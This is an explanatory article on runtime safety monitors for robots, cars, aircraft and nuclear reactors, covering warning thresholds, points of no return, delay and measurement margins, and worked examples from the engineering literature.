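# Runtime safety monitors that intervene before hazard boundaries are reached

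## What is a runtime safety monitor, and why does it act before the hazard boundary?

A runtime safety monitor is a component that observes a system in operation and can alter, block or stop its actions to prevent a hazard. The first nuclear reactor had one in 1942. Engineers now fit them to fighter aircraft, cars and factory robots, and to AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The monitored system may be a machine, the software that controls a machine, a human pilot or an AI model. The monitor's only function is safety, and it intervenes at a warning threshold, a value set some way short of the point where harm occurs.

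Engineers usually add a monitor because the system it watches is too complicated to trust. Nobody can show that a large control program is free of faults, and no set of tests covers every situation a robot will meet among people. A monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, even when the system it watches is not.

### The parts, in one example

In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014) give the example of a robot that must not exceed 3 metres per second, the speed above which they assume harm is inevitable. The monitored system is the robot together with its main control software. The monitor observes the robot's speed through a sensor and has a single rule, which is to intervene by applying the emergency brake if the speed exceeds 2 metres per second. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and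 colleagues (2016) show the same chain for robots in general, from sensor to safety rules to actuator.

A safety invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "the speed stays at or below 3 metres per second". Machin and colleagues ask that it be necessary and sufficient for avoiding the hazard, so that the hazard occurs exactly when the invariant fails. The hazard boundary in this example is 3 metres per second. If the warning threshold, which nuclear engineers call a trip setpoint, is 2 metres per second, the margin between the two is 1 metre per second. In general, a monitor with hazard boundary *V* and margin *m* fires at *V* − *m*.

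The rule triggers the same brake whether the robot speeds up because of a software fault, a steep ramp or a mistaken command from a person, since the speed sensor reading is the same in each case. Machin and colleagues therefore make no assumption about how the main control software behaves. Their model of the robot contains every physically possible movement, and an intervention can only take movements away.

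They assume that damage is immediate and irreversible once the robot breaks the invariant. This is not literally true of most robots, since a machine moving at 3.1 metres per second in an empty hall hurts nobody. It is still a good rule for designers, because it means the monitor must provide all its protection before the boundary is reached. Commercial products follow the same pattern. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, which lists the protective functions of the company's robot arms, includes a joint limit, and the arm slows down or stops before the joint reaches it.

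### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

The two speeds in the example divide the robot's possible states into three bands. Up to 2 metres per second, the robot is in a safe state and the monitor does not intervene. Above 2 and up to 3 metres per second, it is in a warning state and the brake is on. Above 3 metres per second, it is in a catastrophic state.

This division is useful only if every path from a safe state to a catastrophic state crosses a warning state. Speed meets this condition because it is continuous. A robot that accelerates from 1.5 to 3.5 metres per second must pass through every value between 2 and 3, and the rule applies at each of those values. Machin and colleagues include this continuity in their model as a constraint. If the bands are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the number can change by at most one at each step, so it can never jump from 0 to 2. If braking then prevents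 the step from 1 to 2, the robot cannot reach the catastrophic band from either of the lower bands.

Some quantities have no in-between. Machin and colleagues also consider a mobile robot with an arm, which must not extend beyond the robot's base when the robot is moving at or above some speed *V*. The monitor's sensor reports only whether the arm is folded or extended, so there is no margin to be had on the arm. There is one on the speed. Three speed bands and two arm positions make six states:

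| | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (below *V* − *m*) | safe | safe |
| Medium (from *V* − *m* up to *V*) | warning: lock the arm | warning: brake |
| Fast (*V* or above) | warning: lock the arm | catastrophic |

A warning state is a state from which catastrophe is one step away, and the monitor's task is to prevent that step. For example, a robot driving fast with its arm folded satisfies the safety invariant and may continue to do so indefinitely. It is still in a warning state, because one movement of the arm would break the invariant, so the monitor locks the arm. The tradeoff is that the robot can no longer travel at medium speed with its arm out, because the brake slows it each time it tries.

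### Why the boundary itself is too late

Suppose the first robot's monitor waited until the speed reached 3 metres per second before it braked. It takes time for the sensor to register the speed, the monitor to evaluate its rule, and the brake to take effect. If these delays total 0.3 seconds while a faulty program accelerates the robot at 2 metres per second per second, the robot gains another 0.6 metres per second and peaks at 3.6. The invariant is broken even though the monitor worked exactly as specified. With the threshold at 2 metres per second, the same fault and brake give a peak of 2.6.

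An early warning threshold does not help if the monitor intervenes late. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) models an airport robot's brake as reliable only when the robot has just crossed the warning threshold. If the robot has already spent some time in the warning band, its true speed may be just below the limit, and its inertia will then carry it over the limit even if it brakes.

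*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The only invariant, that the car must not hit the wall, still holds, but the car will hit it in about 14 milliseconds and no brake can prevent the collision. A monitor that checked only whether the invariant currently held would report no violation.

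We need two sets of states to describe the car's situation. The allowed set contains all states in which no safety invariant is currently violated, and the car is still in it. The safe set is the part of the allowed set from which some available intervention can prevent a violation for all future time, and the car has already left it. The edge of the safe set is the point of no return. Between that edge and the wall, the car has not yet crashed, but a collision is certain. Hobbs and colleagues also give an aircraft example. A wingman must keep at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At slightly more than 30 metres, the wingman obeys the rule but may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

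How much of the allowed set is safe depends on the system's means of avoiding the hazard. A car with good brakes has a larger safe set than one with worn brakes, even when the wall is in the same place. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of a system together with its controller, undefined for the machine alone. The largest safe set that any permissible control could achieve is called the viability kernel.

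The robot has a point of no return too. With the figures assumed above, it is 2.4 metres per second under full acceleration, because the robot gains another 0.6 during the delay and reaches exactly 3. At 2.2 metres per second the robot is in a warning state but still inside the safe set, because the brake is on and will keep it below the limit. At 2.7 it is still in the allowed set, but the brake can no longer keep it below the limit. A warning threshold therefore has to come before the point of no return, which may be well before the hazard boundary. The threshold of 2 metres per second is low enough for this imaginary brake, but would be too high for one that took three times as long to act.

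### Intervening, warning and recording

Many monitors cannot intervene at all. Masson explains that in runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a monitor typically reads a stream of events from a running program and issues a verdict on whether the program satisfies some property. It may do this after the run, from stored logs. One such monitor observed the internal communications of an autonomous research vehicle without sending anything back. These monitors are valuable for finding faults and cannot disturb the system they observe, but something else must act on the verdict in time to prevent the hazard.

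A monitor that can only warn a person relies on that person to act. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that an automatic voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then the command to pull up, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The warnings were correct, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

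### Monitoring and checking in advance

Runtime monitoring also differs from checking a design before anyone uses it. The most thorough advance check is model checking, in which a program explores every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system. This covers far more behaviour than any monitor observes, but it requires a model, and the model can have too many states for a computer to explore. Testing needs no model, but it covers only the situations the testers thought to try. A monitor checks only the run in progress, and it can do so even when the system's internal workings are unknown.

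This changes what engineers need to prove. If the monitor is sound, verifying it does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term way to certify autonomous controllers that engineers cannot verify by traditional methods, but they add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. Engineers can also combine monitoring with formal verification. Machin and colleagues use model checking to find the monitor's rules, and monitors can check whether the assumptions behind an earlier proof still hold in operation.

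### False alarms, missed detections and nuisance interventions

One way a monitor can fail is a false alarm, where it fires even though no hazard would have followed. For example, the robot reaches 2.1 metres per second on a slight slope and would have stayed at that speed, but the brake stops it abruptly. The other is a missed detection, where the monitor doesn't fire even though a hazard is coming. One obvious cause is faulty observations. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground. Masson reports that the robot was unable to detect him, and a monitor reading the same sensors would presumably have missed him too.

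A nuisance intervention is a subtler fault, in which the monitor responds to a real danger but acts earlier than a competent operator would. The developers of Auto GCAS counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it came after the point when an alert pilot would have pulled up.

False alarms are hard to count. Once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what the robot would have done otherwise, so judging that no hazard would have followed requires a reconstruction. Missed detections are easier to count because they leave damage, or at least a record of an exceeded limit in the log.

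A monitor that kept the emergency brake on permanently would have no missed detections, but the robot would be useless as well as safe. Engineers therefore also ask for permissiveness, the degree to which a monitor leaves the system able to do its work. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary from LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where Machin and Masson worked, gives the minimum requirement for a mobile robot, which must always be able to return to a nonzero speed.

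### From reactor trips to AI agents

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, which had a safety rod that would insert itself automatically if the reaction reached a pre-set level. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* gives the rod's nickname as ZIP. According to the US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the rod slammed into the pile late that morning because its trigger level was too low; an account in Time adds that the reaction was not yet self-sustaining. This false alarm came some hours before the reactor first ran. A US rule that dates from December 1968, given in its current form in eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, requires operators to choose settings so that automatic protection corrects an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. By 1991 the idea of a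 separate protective component had reached the literature on computer control as the "safety bag", and later authors called it a "guardian agent" (2000) and an "emergency layer" (2011), among other names.

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one that can replace it. Aerospace engineers came to call the wider family "run time assurance", and Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. Safety engineers knew online monitoring well but had to adapt it to AI, as Kaakai and Raffi observe in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey monitors for the learned components that cars and surgical robots use to perceive their surroundings. Schirmer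 (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, applies monitors to both the learned components of drones and their flight operations. In the 2020s developers also began to place monitors around language models and the AI agents built on them. These monitors have to stop a sentence or a computer command, and no physical law fixes the hazard boundary.

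## How far from the hazard boundary must the monitor act?

A warning threshold has to come before the point of no return, so the designer first has to find that point. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a vehicle driving straight at a wall, which takes a few lines of algebra. The designer then has to move the threshold further from the hazard to allow for delay and uncertainty.

### Braking before a wall

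Suppose the vehicle is *d* metres from the wall and approaching at *v* metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s², a low figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A full stop takes *v* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the vehicle travels *v*²/2 metres while braking. It avoids hitting the wall only if *v*²/2 is no more than *d*, so the highest safe speed is √(2*d*). At 8 metres, that is 4 metres per second. A vehicle doing 5 metres per second at the same distance is still in the allowed set, but it will hit the wall at 3 metres per second even if it brakes at once.

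Engineers usually describe the safe set with a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x* that is at least 0 on the safe set and negative elsewhere. Here the state is the distance *d* and the speed *v*, and for an approaching vehicle *h* = 2*d* − *v*². At 8 metres, *h* is 7 at a speed of 3, 0 at a speed of 4 and −9 at a speed of 5. For a vehicle that is stationary or backing away, *h* is *d*. With brakes of strength *b*, the function for an approaching vehicle becomes 2*bd* − *v*², so brakes twice as strong halve the distance needed to stop from a given speed.

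The designer also needs a guarantee that *h* will never fall below zero once the backup controller is in charge. Nagumo's theorem, a result about differential equations, reduces this to a check on the edge of the set: wherever *h* is zero, the backup controller must keep it from falling. Full braking passes the check. As the vehicle moves, 2*d* shrinks at a rate of 2*v* and *v*² shrinks at exactly the same rate, so *h* stays at zero until the vehicle comes to rest touching the wall. If the main controller accelerates at 1 m/s² instead, *h* falls at a rate of 4*v*, which is 16 per second at a speed of 4. A simple monitor therefore switches to the backup controller when *h* drops to some small positive value. (Hobbs and colleagues print this condition with the inequality the wrong way round, though their explanation is correct.)

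A vehicle that could swerve as well as brake would have a larger safe set, because it could escape from some states where braking alone would be too late. The same paper mentions a system for avoiding mid-air collisions that considers nine manoeuvres. When several manoeuvres are available, a popular strategy is to wait until only one still works and then carry it out.

### What delay adds

So far the brakes have acted the moment the monitor fires. Suppose instead that braking starts 0.5 seconds after the vehicle crosses the warning threshold. At a constant 4 metres per second, the vehicle travels 2 metres in that time and then needs the same 8 metres to stop, so the threshold has to be 10 metres from the hazard boundary.

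But the monitor exists because the main controller may be faulty, and a faulty controller may well be accelerating the vehicle. If the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² until the brakes act, it travels 2.125 metres during the delay and reaches 4.5 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 10.125 metres, so the vehicle needs 12.25 metres in total, 4.25 more than if the brakes acted immediately. Half of the extra distance is covered during the delay, and the other half comes from braking from a higher speed. With a threshold of 10 metres, this vehicle would hit the wall at about 2.1 m/s.

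In general, with a delay of *ρ* seconds, a greatest possible acceleration *A* and brakes of strength *b*, the distance needed is

*vρ* + ½*Aρ*² + (*v* + *Aρ*)² / 2*b*.

The designer can also fix the distance and solve for the speed. At 8 metres from the wall, the half-second delay lowers the highest safe speed from 4 metres per second to about 3.1.

A digital monitor reads its sensors at intervals, which accounts for part of the delay. In the worst case, the vehicle crosses the threshold just after one reading, and the monitor doesn't detect the crossing until the next. Computation and actuation account for the rest, as with the robot's brake.

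Hobbs and colleagues simulate a monitor that runs ten times a second. The vehicle starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, under a controller that commands full acceleration. By the formula, *h* reaches zero after about 1.32 seconds, so the vehicle is still in the safe set at the 1.3-second reading but outside it at the next, at 1.4 seconds. A monitor that checked only the present state would not brake until 1.4 seconds, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 0.65 metres per second. Their algorithm computes the state the vehicle would reach by the next reading under the controller's command, and brakes if that state is outside the safe set.

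The sampling interval is easy to overlook. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues verified a braking system of this kind at NASA using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They treated the main controller as a black box, assuming only that its acceleration could not exceed *A* and that the brakes could slow the vehicle at the same rate. They discovered how short the sampling interval had to be while working through the proof. If the vehicle starts at rest and has *L* metres in which to stop, the interval must not exceed √(*L*/*A*). For 8 metres and 1 m/s², that is about 2.8 seconds. A vehicle that accelerates for 2.8 seconds between samples reaches the halfway point at 2.8 metres per second and needs the remaining 4 metres to stop.

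When the sensor is a camera, computation can make up much of the delay. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, built an experimental monitor that slows a robot arm when a person comes near. Its delay includes the time to capture an image, detect the person with a neural network, calculate the person's 3D position and change the robot's speed. To measure the total delay, they flashed a lamp and timed how long the robot took to reach its reduced speed, repeating this for 300 seconds with each network. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

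A threshold has to allow for the longest delay, because one based on the average would make the monitor act too late in many cases. Motion and Mechatronics describes two ways to find the total response time under ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective devices around machines. Engineers can measure it ten times and use the highest result, or calculate it by adding the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.

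### Calculating the safe set beforehand

The wall example has an exact formula for *h*, but most systems do not. One way to find a safe set for them is to look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases under the backup controller. If all the states where this quantity is below some fixed level lie in the allowed set, they form a safe set, because the backup controller keeps the system within them.

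Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. On a graph of position against speed, the allowed set is a square. Their Lyapunov function gives an ellipse inside the square that covers about 69 per cent of its area. Every state in the ellipse is safe. Engineers call such a set conservative because it leaves out some safe states, in which a monitor that relied on it would intervene unnecessarily.

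Once the designer has a formula for the set, the monitor only has to evaluate *h* at the current state, which even a small onboard computer can do quickly. Finding the set is harder. If the equations of motion are polynomials, software can search for a Lyapunov function, though this takes a moderate to large amount of computation. Other methods cover the space of possible states with a grid. At 100 points per variable, a grid for two variables has 10,000 points, but one for eight variables has 10 million billion. For complex systems the calculation can become intractable, and the sets that engineers can compute may be much smaller than the true safe set. Engineers also have to recompute them when the surroundings change, for example when someone puts up another wall.

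### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

The alternative is to test only the state at hand. At each step, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state that the main controller's command would lead to. It lets the command through if the simulated path stays in the allowed set and ends in a backup set, whose states are already known to be safe for all future time. The path must end in the backup set because the simulation checks safety only up to its own end.

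For a car, the backup set can be the states in which it is standing still at the side of the road. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can fly in a circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays far enough from its neighbour. The simulation lets the monitor accept a much larger set of states than the backup set. In the spring example, the ellipse can serve as the backup set, and the monitor can then also accept states outside it from which the weight returns to the ellipse without leaving the square. Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground, also predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain.

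Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on the wall example and found that they behave almost identically. The difference matters in larger systems, where engineers can usually simulate one manoeuvre but often can't calculate the whole safe set. Simulation is also easier to adapt to changes, since engineers only have to update its parameters.

Its main weakness is sensitivity to model errors, which grows with the length of the prediction. Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall at 4 metres per second, and its brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² when the simulation assumes 1 m/s². The simulated position is wrong by 5 centimetres after one second of braking and by 80 centimetres after four. The simulated vehicle stops after 8 metres and the real one after about 8.9. A larger backup set reduces this problem because it allows a shorter simulation. However, the designer has to calculate the larger set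 beforehand, so in practice the two methods overlap.

The result also depends on which manoeuvre the monitor simulates. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a vehicle that cannot slow down and always turns in the same direction to avoid a barrier. If it is heading straight for the barrier, it needs one turning radius of distance. If it is travelling parallel to the barrier and turns towards it, it needs two, because the turn first brings it closer, whereas carrying straight on would have needed no room. A monitor limited to this manoeuvre would intervene well before the true point of no return.

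A simulation may also take too long to finish. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, solve this by storing the last plan that passed the check. At each step, a backup planner proposes a sequence of commands, starting with the main controller's command. If the monitor can show that the sequence is safe for all future time, the sequence replaces the stored plan. If the monitor cannot show this, or runs out of time, the system continues with the old plan.

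The system provably stays safe whatever the main controller or the planner does, provided it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. This is because each step carries out the first command of a plan the monitor has already checked, and the rest of that plan is still safe. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. With the monitor in place, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The proof depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

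### Reachable sets when the dynamics are uncertain

Wind, worn brakes and simplifications in the model make the real path differ from the simulated one. Engineers can represent these effects by adding a disturbance to the equations of motion and allowing it to take any value within stated bounds. The states that the system could then be in at a given time make up the reachable set.

Suppose the designer knows only that the vehicle brakes at between 0.9 and 1 m/s². If it starts braking at 4 metres per second, its possible positions after one second span 5 centimetres, and it stops between 8 and 8.9 metres from where braking began. The monitor must start braking while every possible stopping point is still short of the wall, so with no delay the threshold is 8.9 metres from the wall. In general, the whole reachable set under the backup controller has to avoid the hazard and end up inside the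 backup set.

Exact reachable sets are difficult to compute, so a monitor can use a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain the true set. This is safe because the shape includes every state the system can reach. It may also include states the system cannot reach, which can make the monitor intervene earlier than necessary.

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan showed that reachable sets can be computed fast enough during flight for small drones. They flew two quadrotors, each in a vertical plane, and described the pair with eight variables. For many systems, a technique called mixed monotonicity encloses the reachable set in a box using a single simulation of a related system with twice as many variables. The monitor then only has to check the box's 256 corners. Computing the reachable set took less than 5 milliseconds on a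 small onboard computer, and choosing a safe command took less than 1 millisecond more, so the monitor could run 100 times a second. When a deliberately unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, the monitor kept them apart.

The guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed bounds. If the bounds are too narrow, a strong gust can carry a drone out of its computed box. If they are too wide, the box becomes so large that the monitor interferes with ordinary flight.

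### The minimum following distance for cars

On the road, the hazard is often another moving car. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, proposed rules for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The RSS minimum following distance assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes.

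Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. Let *b* be the braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve and *B* the hardest braking expected of the front car. The minimum distance is

*vρ* + ½*Aρ*² + (*v* + *Aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance needed before a wall, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes. If the front car is stationary, the last term disappears and the figures from the wall example give 12.25 metres again.

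Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values of the parameters open. For illustration, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4. The front car may brake at 8. The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

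| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 57 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |
| Rear car can brake only at 2 m/s² | 96 m |

If the distance falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than *A*, and after that it must brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. Two cars cannot collide without first getting closer than the minimum distance, and when they first cross that minimum, the rear car still has just enough room to respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for cars driving towards each other. Cars driving towards each other each need their own stopping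 distance, so two of the vehicles from the wall example would need 24.5 metres between them.

The formula relies on the rear car braking less hard than the front car. Suppose that, with the other figures unchanged, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula then gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front one. But the gap shrinks by about 1.9 metres before it begins to grow, so cars that started closer than that would collide. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that derives separate formulas for the two cases.

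The RSS threshold also assumes that the front car brakes no harder than *B*, so it is not a physical point of no return. If the front car brakes harder, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. A very large *B* would make this less likely, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide what drivers may reasonably assume about one another.

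A different approach is to predict everywhere other vehicles could be and check that the car's planned path avoids those places. Hoffmann and colleagues note that this approach, which applies reachability analysis to traffic, is more complex because vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. Other researchers have reduced the number of possibilities by leaving out unrealistic or illegal manoeuvres, which again relies on assumptions about how people drive.

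Hoffmann and colleagues focus more on the car's own brakes. Both approaches assume fixed limits on what a car can do, which become wrong if a fault or an internal protection mechanism restricts the brakes. As the last row of the table shows, a car whose braking has halved needs more than twice the distance. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore estimate how soon such a restriction will take effect and adjust the RSS parameters beforehand, so that the car increases its distance while it can still brake properly. They tested this in a driving simulator, and the runtime checks used less than 1 per cent of the platform's processing capacity.

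### The protective separation distance for robots

A robot in a factory has to keep its distance from people, who can walk towards it at any moment. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the minimum as a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r.

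*S*h is the distance the person can cover before the danger is over. *S*r is how far the robot moves before it begins to react, and *S*s is how far it moves while stopping. *C* allows for a person reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and the two *Z* terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. The required separation depends on the current speeds, so the monitor has to keep recalculating it. Bricher and Müller report that if the monitor cannot measure the person's speed, it must use 1.6 metres per second when the person is more than half a metre away and 2 metres per second when they are closer.

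*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses a simplified version in which the first three terms become

(*v*r + *v*h) × *t*1 + (*v*r/2 + *v*h) × *t*2.

Here *v*r and *v*h are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other, *t*1 is the combined delay of the sensor and the controller, and *t*2 is the robot's stopping time. The second part uses half the robot's speed, which is its average speed while it brakes to a stop, but the person's full speed, because the person may not slow down.

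Suppose the robot and the person move towards each other at 1 and 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 to stop. The gap between them shrinks by 0.52 metres during the delay and 0.63 during braking. Adding an illustrative 0.2 metres for reach and 0.1 for measurement error gives a protective separation distance of 1.45 metres. The person's movement accounts for 0.8 metres of this and the robot's for 0.35. Slowing the robot helps mostly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. At half the speed, with the same braking strength, it would stop in 0.15 seconds and the distance would fall to about 1 metre.

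Bricher and Müller leave out the stopping distance *S*s. When someone approaches, their robot slows instead of stopping, to a speed at which a collision would stay within the specification's force and pressure limits for the part of the body it might hit. The hazard boundary is then a harmful impact, whereas the usual formula is meant to prevent any contact with a moving robot. In their experiments, the robot completed its task in up to 15 per cent less time than with conventional safety technology, though they present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified system.

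Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes the specification. According to IBF Solutions, speed and separation monitoring is now one of the types of collaboration in part 2 of the standard, which covers complete robot installations. ISO 13855 also changed in 2025. According to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organisation, that standard's basic distance formula now includes a supplement that depends on the application. The supplement can cover measurement uncertainty, unwanted reflections and brakes that lose torque as they age.

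## How much extra margin do imperfect measurements require?

The monitor in the wall example had exact measurements of the vehicle's speed and distance, but real instruments are always slightly wrong. If a pressure gauge reads 20 units low, a monitor that relies on it won't intervene until the pressure is 20 units above the warning threshold. The designer can lower the threshold to compensate, but nobody knows the error in advance, and a threshold that is too low will stop the system when nothing is wrong.

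Nuclear engineers have a standard procedure for this problem. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, 2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a method it accepts for meeting the 1968 rule on safety limits. Operators may use other methods if they can justify them.

### The ladder of limits

For a rising pressure, engineers work with five values. The highest is the safety limit, the hazard boundary, which protects the physical barriers that hold back radioactivity. Below it is the analytical limit, the pressure at which the plant's accident analysis assumes that protection starts. The limiting trip setpoint is the highest setting that still allows for instrument error. Technicians set the channel (the chain of instruments from sensor to trip signal) to the nominal trip setpoint, the warning threshold. The lowest value is the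 upper limit of normal operation.

Arnholt's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011) sets out this ladder for mPower, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor design, and works through an example for one pressure channel. Pressures are in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig). The example gives no figures for the top and bottom of the ladder.

| Value | Example | What the gap below it pays for |
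|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | not given | response time and modelling error |
| Analytical limit | 1047.0 psig | instrument uncertainty (31.4 psi) |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 1015.6 psig | discretionary margin (55.0 psi) |
| Nominal trip setpoint | 960.6 psig | room to operate without spurious trips |
| Upper limit of normal operation | not given | |

The gap between the safety limit and the analytical limit covers the reaction delay, since pressure keeps rising while the signal travels and the control rods drop. It also covers errors in the computer model of the accident. ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) explains that accident analyses typically include the instruments' response time but not their accuracy, so engineers need a separate allowance for instrument error. They also have to avoid counting the same delay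 twice. In *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, Hutchins (2014) passes on an objection from NuScale, a reactor developer, to an NRC draft that would have included delays in the instrument uncertainty as well.

The ladder is simpler than most real cases because the safety limit and the analytical limit usually apply to different variables, as one commenter pointed out in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). A plant may trip on coolant temperature to protect a quantity that no sensor can measure directly. Engineers then cannot find the gap by subtracting one limit from the other, and only the accident analysis connects the two. The commenter therefore called a diagram in the industry standard misleading. The NRC replied that the diagram shows the two limits only for illustration.

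### Combining the errors

The mPower channel consists of a pressure transmitter and a digital protection system. The transmitter has a span of 1,100 psi, from 100 to 1,200 psig. Arnholt lists seven sources of error:

| Source of error | Size (psi) | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (temperature, humidity, radiation, vibration) | 27.50 | 756.3 | 76.8% |
| Drift between calibrations | 13.75 | 189.1 | 19.2% |
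| Tolerance allowed when setting the channel | 5.50 | 30.3 | 3.1% |
| Accuracy of the transmitter | 2.75 | 7.6 | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of the digital system | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Test equipment | 0.69 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
| Power supply | 0.55 | 0.3 | under 0.1% |

Engineers square the seven errors, add the squares and take the square root. The squares total 985.1, and the square root is 31.4 psi. Subtracting this from the analytical limit of 1047.0 psig gives the limiting setpoint of 1015.6 psig. Engineers don't add the errors directly, which would give 51.8 psi, because all seven are very unlikely to reach their full size at once and in the same direction when they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

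Because the errors are squared, the largest ones dominate. Environment and drift account for 96 per cent of the total, and leaving out the other five sources would reduce the allowance by only 0.6 psi. A perfect digital system would save about 0.02 psi. Halving the environmental error, which makes up most of the allowance, would save 11 psi. Arnholt did not measure this error but set it at 2.5 per cent of the span, and describes that value as conservative compared with the manufacturer's data.

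A bias is an error that always has the same sign, so engineers cannot rely on other errors to cancel it. Suppose the transmitter always read 10 psi low. Adding 10 psi to the allowance would raise it from 31.4 to 41.4 psi and cover the whole bias. If engineers instead combined the bias with the other errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the allowance would rise only to 32.9 psi, covering 1.5 psi of the 10 psi bias. Technicians can remove a known bias when they calibrate the instrument. If engineers know a bias's size but not its direction, they assume the worse direction. The mPower example assumes no biases.

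Arnholt then subtracts a further 55 psi, or 5 per cent of the span, to reach the nominal setpoint of 960.6 psig. A diagram prints this margin as 5.5, but the text and the arithmetic use 55. The margin is discretionary, based on engineering judgement, and here it is larger than the whole calculated uncertainty. Arnholt includes it to allow for rounding errors and to avoid spurious trips (false alarms that shut down the reactor). The second reason is puzzling, because a lower setpoint is closer to normal operation and makes spurious trips more likely. Arnholt acknowledges elsewhere that the margin may have to be very small or zero when the setpoint is close to the normal operating point.

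More accurate instruments let operators recover some of this margin. A commenter in the NRC's response document lists more than 20 US nuclear plants that raised their maximum power by between 1.3 and 1.7 per cent after fitting a more accurate flow meter. These changes concerned the permitted power level, not a trip setpoint, but the reasoning is the same. According to the same commenter, the LaSalle County plant asked in 2006 to raise a limit on cooling-water temperature from 100 to 101.5 degrees Fahrenheit, citing better thermometers. The NRC refused because the plant had not shown that they were accurate enough.

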